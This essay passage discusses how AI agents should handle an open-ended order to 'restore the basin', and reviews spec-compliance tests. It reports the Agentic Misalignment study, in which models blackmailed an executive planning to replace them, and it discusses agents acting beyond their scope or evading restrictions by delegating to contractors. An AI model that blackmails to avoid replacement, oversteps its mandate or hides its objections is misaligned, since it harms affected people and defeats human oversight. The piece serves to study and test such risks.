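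In the last version, the ministry tells the agent only to "restore the basin", and the agent comes up with the grazing ban itself. It has access to the permit system and could start at once. This agent should be the most cautious of the four about acting, because no human has chosen the policy it would carry out. The ministry may have meant planting trees. Korinek and Balwit point out that a principal has to work out its goals, convey them to the agent and rely on the agent to turn them into the right actions. "Restore the basin" could go wrong at any of those stages.

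OpenAI's 2025 rules deal with this version quite well. They required models to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out what they may do, which side effects are acceptable and when they must stop to ask. A model may not go beyond that scope even if that seems best for the user. Since nobody in the ministry mentioned ending anyone's livelihood, the agent should finish its plan, present the ban as one of several options, and wait. Mowshowitz notes that under the 2026 rules, models should not evade restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not cancel permits should not hire a contractor to fence off the tracks to the pasture.

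### How models behave in tests

A published rule protects the herders only if models follow it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against 118 rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. They wrote 2,360 prompts with the help of an AI model, 20 for each rule. AI models then judged whether each answer complied with the rule.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's 74% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 79%. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's 64% of the time, but those rules came from a 2022 project on an earlier chatbot called Sparrow, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that had produced both good and bad answers, so the scores do not show how often these models break the rules in ordinary conversations.

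Newer models were not clearly better. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less closely than the older GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's less closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, when OpenAI released a set of its own tests in March 2026, it reported broad improvement over time, a small part of which it attributed to judging older models by newer rules. The two results come from different models and tests, so both could be right.

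OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in a new situation, and an eviction order is probably new to most models.

Conflicts between values are especially difficult. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to favour one reasonable value over another. Twelve leading models gave substantially different kinds of answers to more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models all broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often when they disagreed strongly with each other. Strong disagreement is often a sign that the rules are vague or contradictory. More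 examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the 2026 version have obvious answers and so teach models little about hard cases.

Models have also acted covertly in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email, gave them a goal, and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, and developers have since replaced these models. Even so, a ministry should not assume that an agent that objects to an order will say so.

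SpecEval scored single answers to single prompts, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would behave while carrying out a plan for weeks. The ministry should run its own test before it gives an agent control of the permits. It could build a copy of the permit system and order the agent 200 times to carry out a plan that takes away people's livelihoods. The people harmed would be herders in half of the runs and shopkeepers with the same incomes and losses in the other half. If the agent paused for a human decision in 90 of the 100 runs with shopkeepers but only 60 of the 100 with herders, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The ministry would then know that the agent gives less weight to the herders' losses, and could keep it away from their permits.
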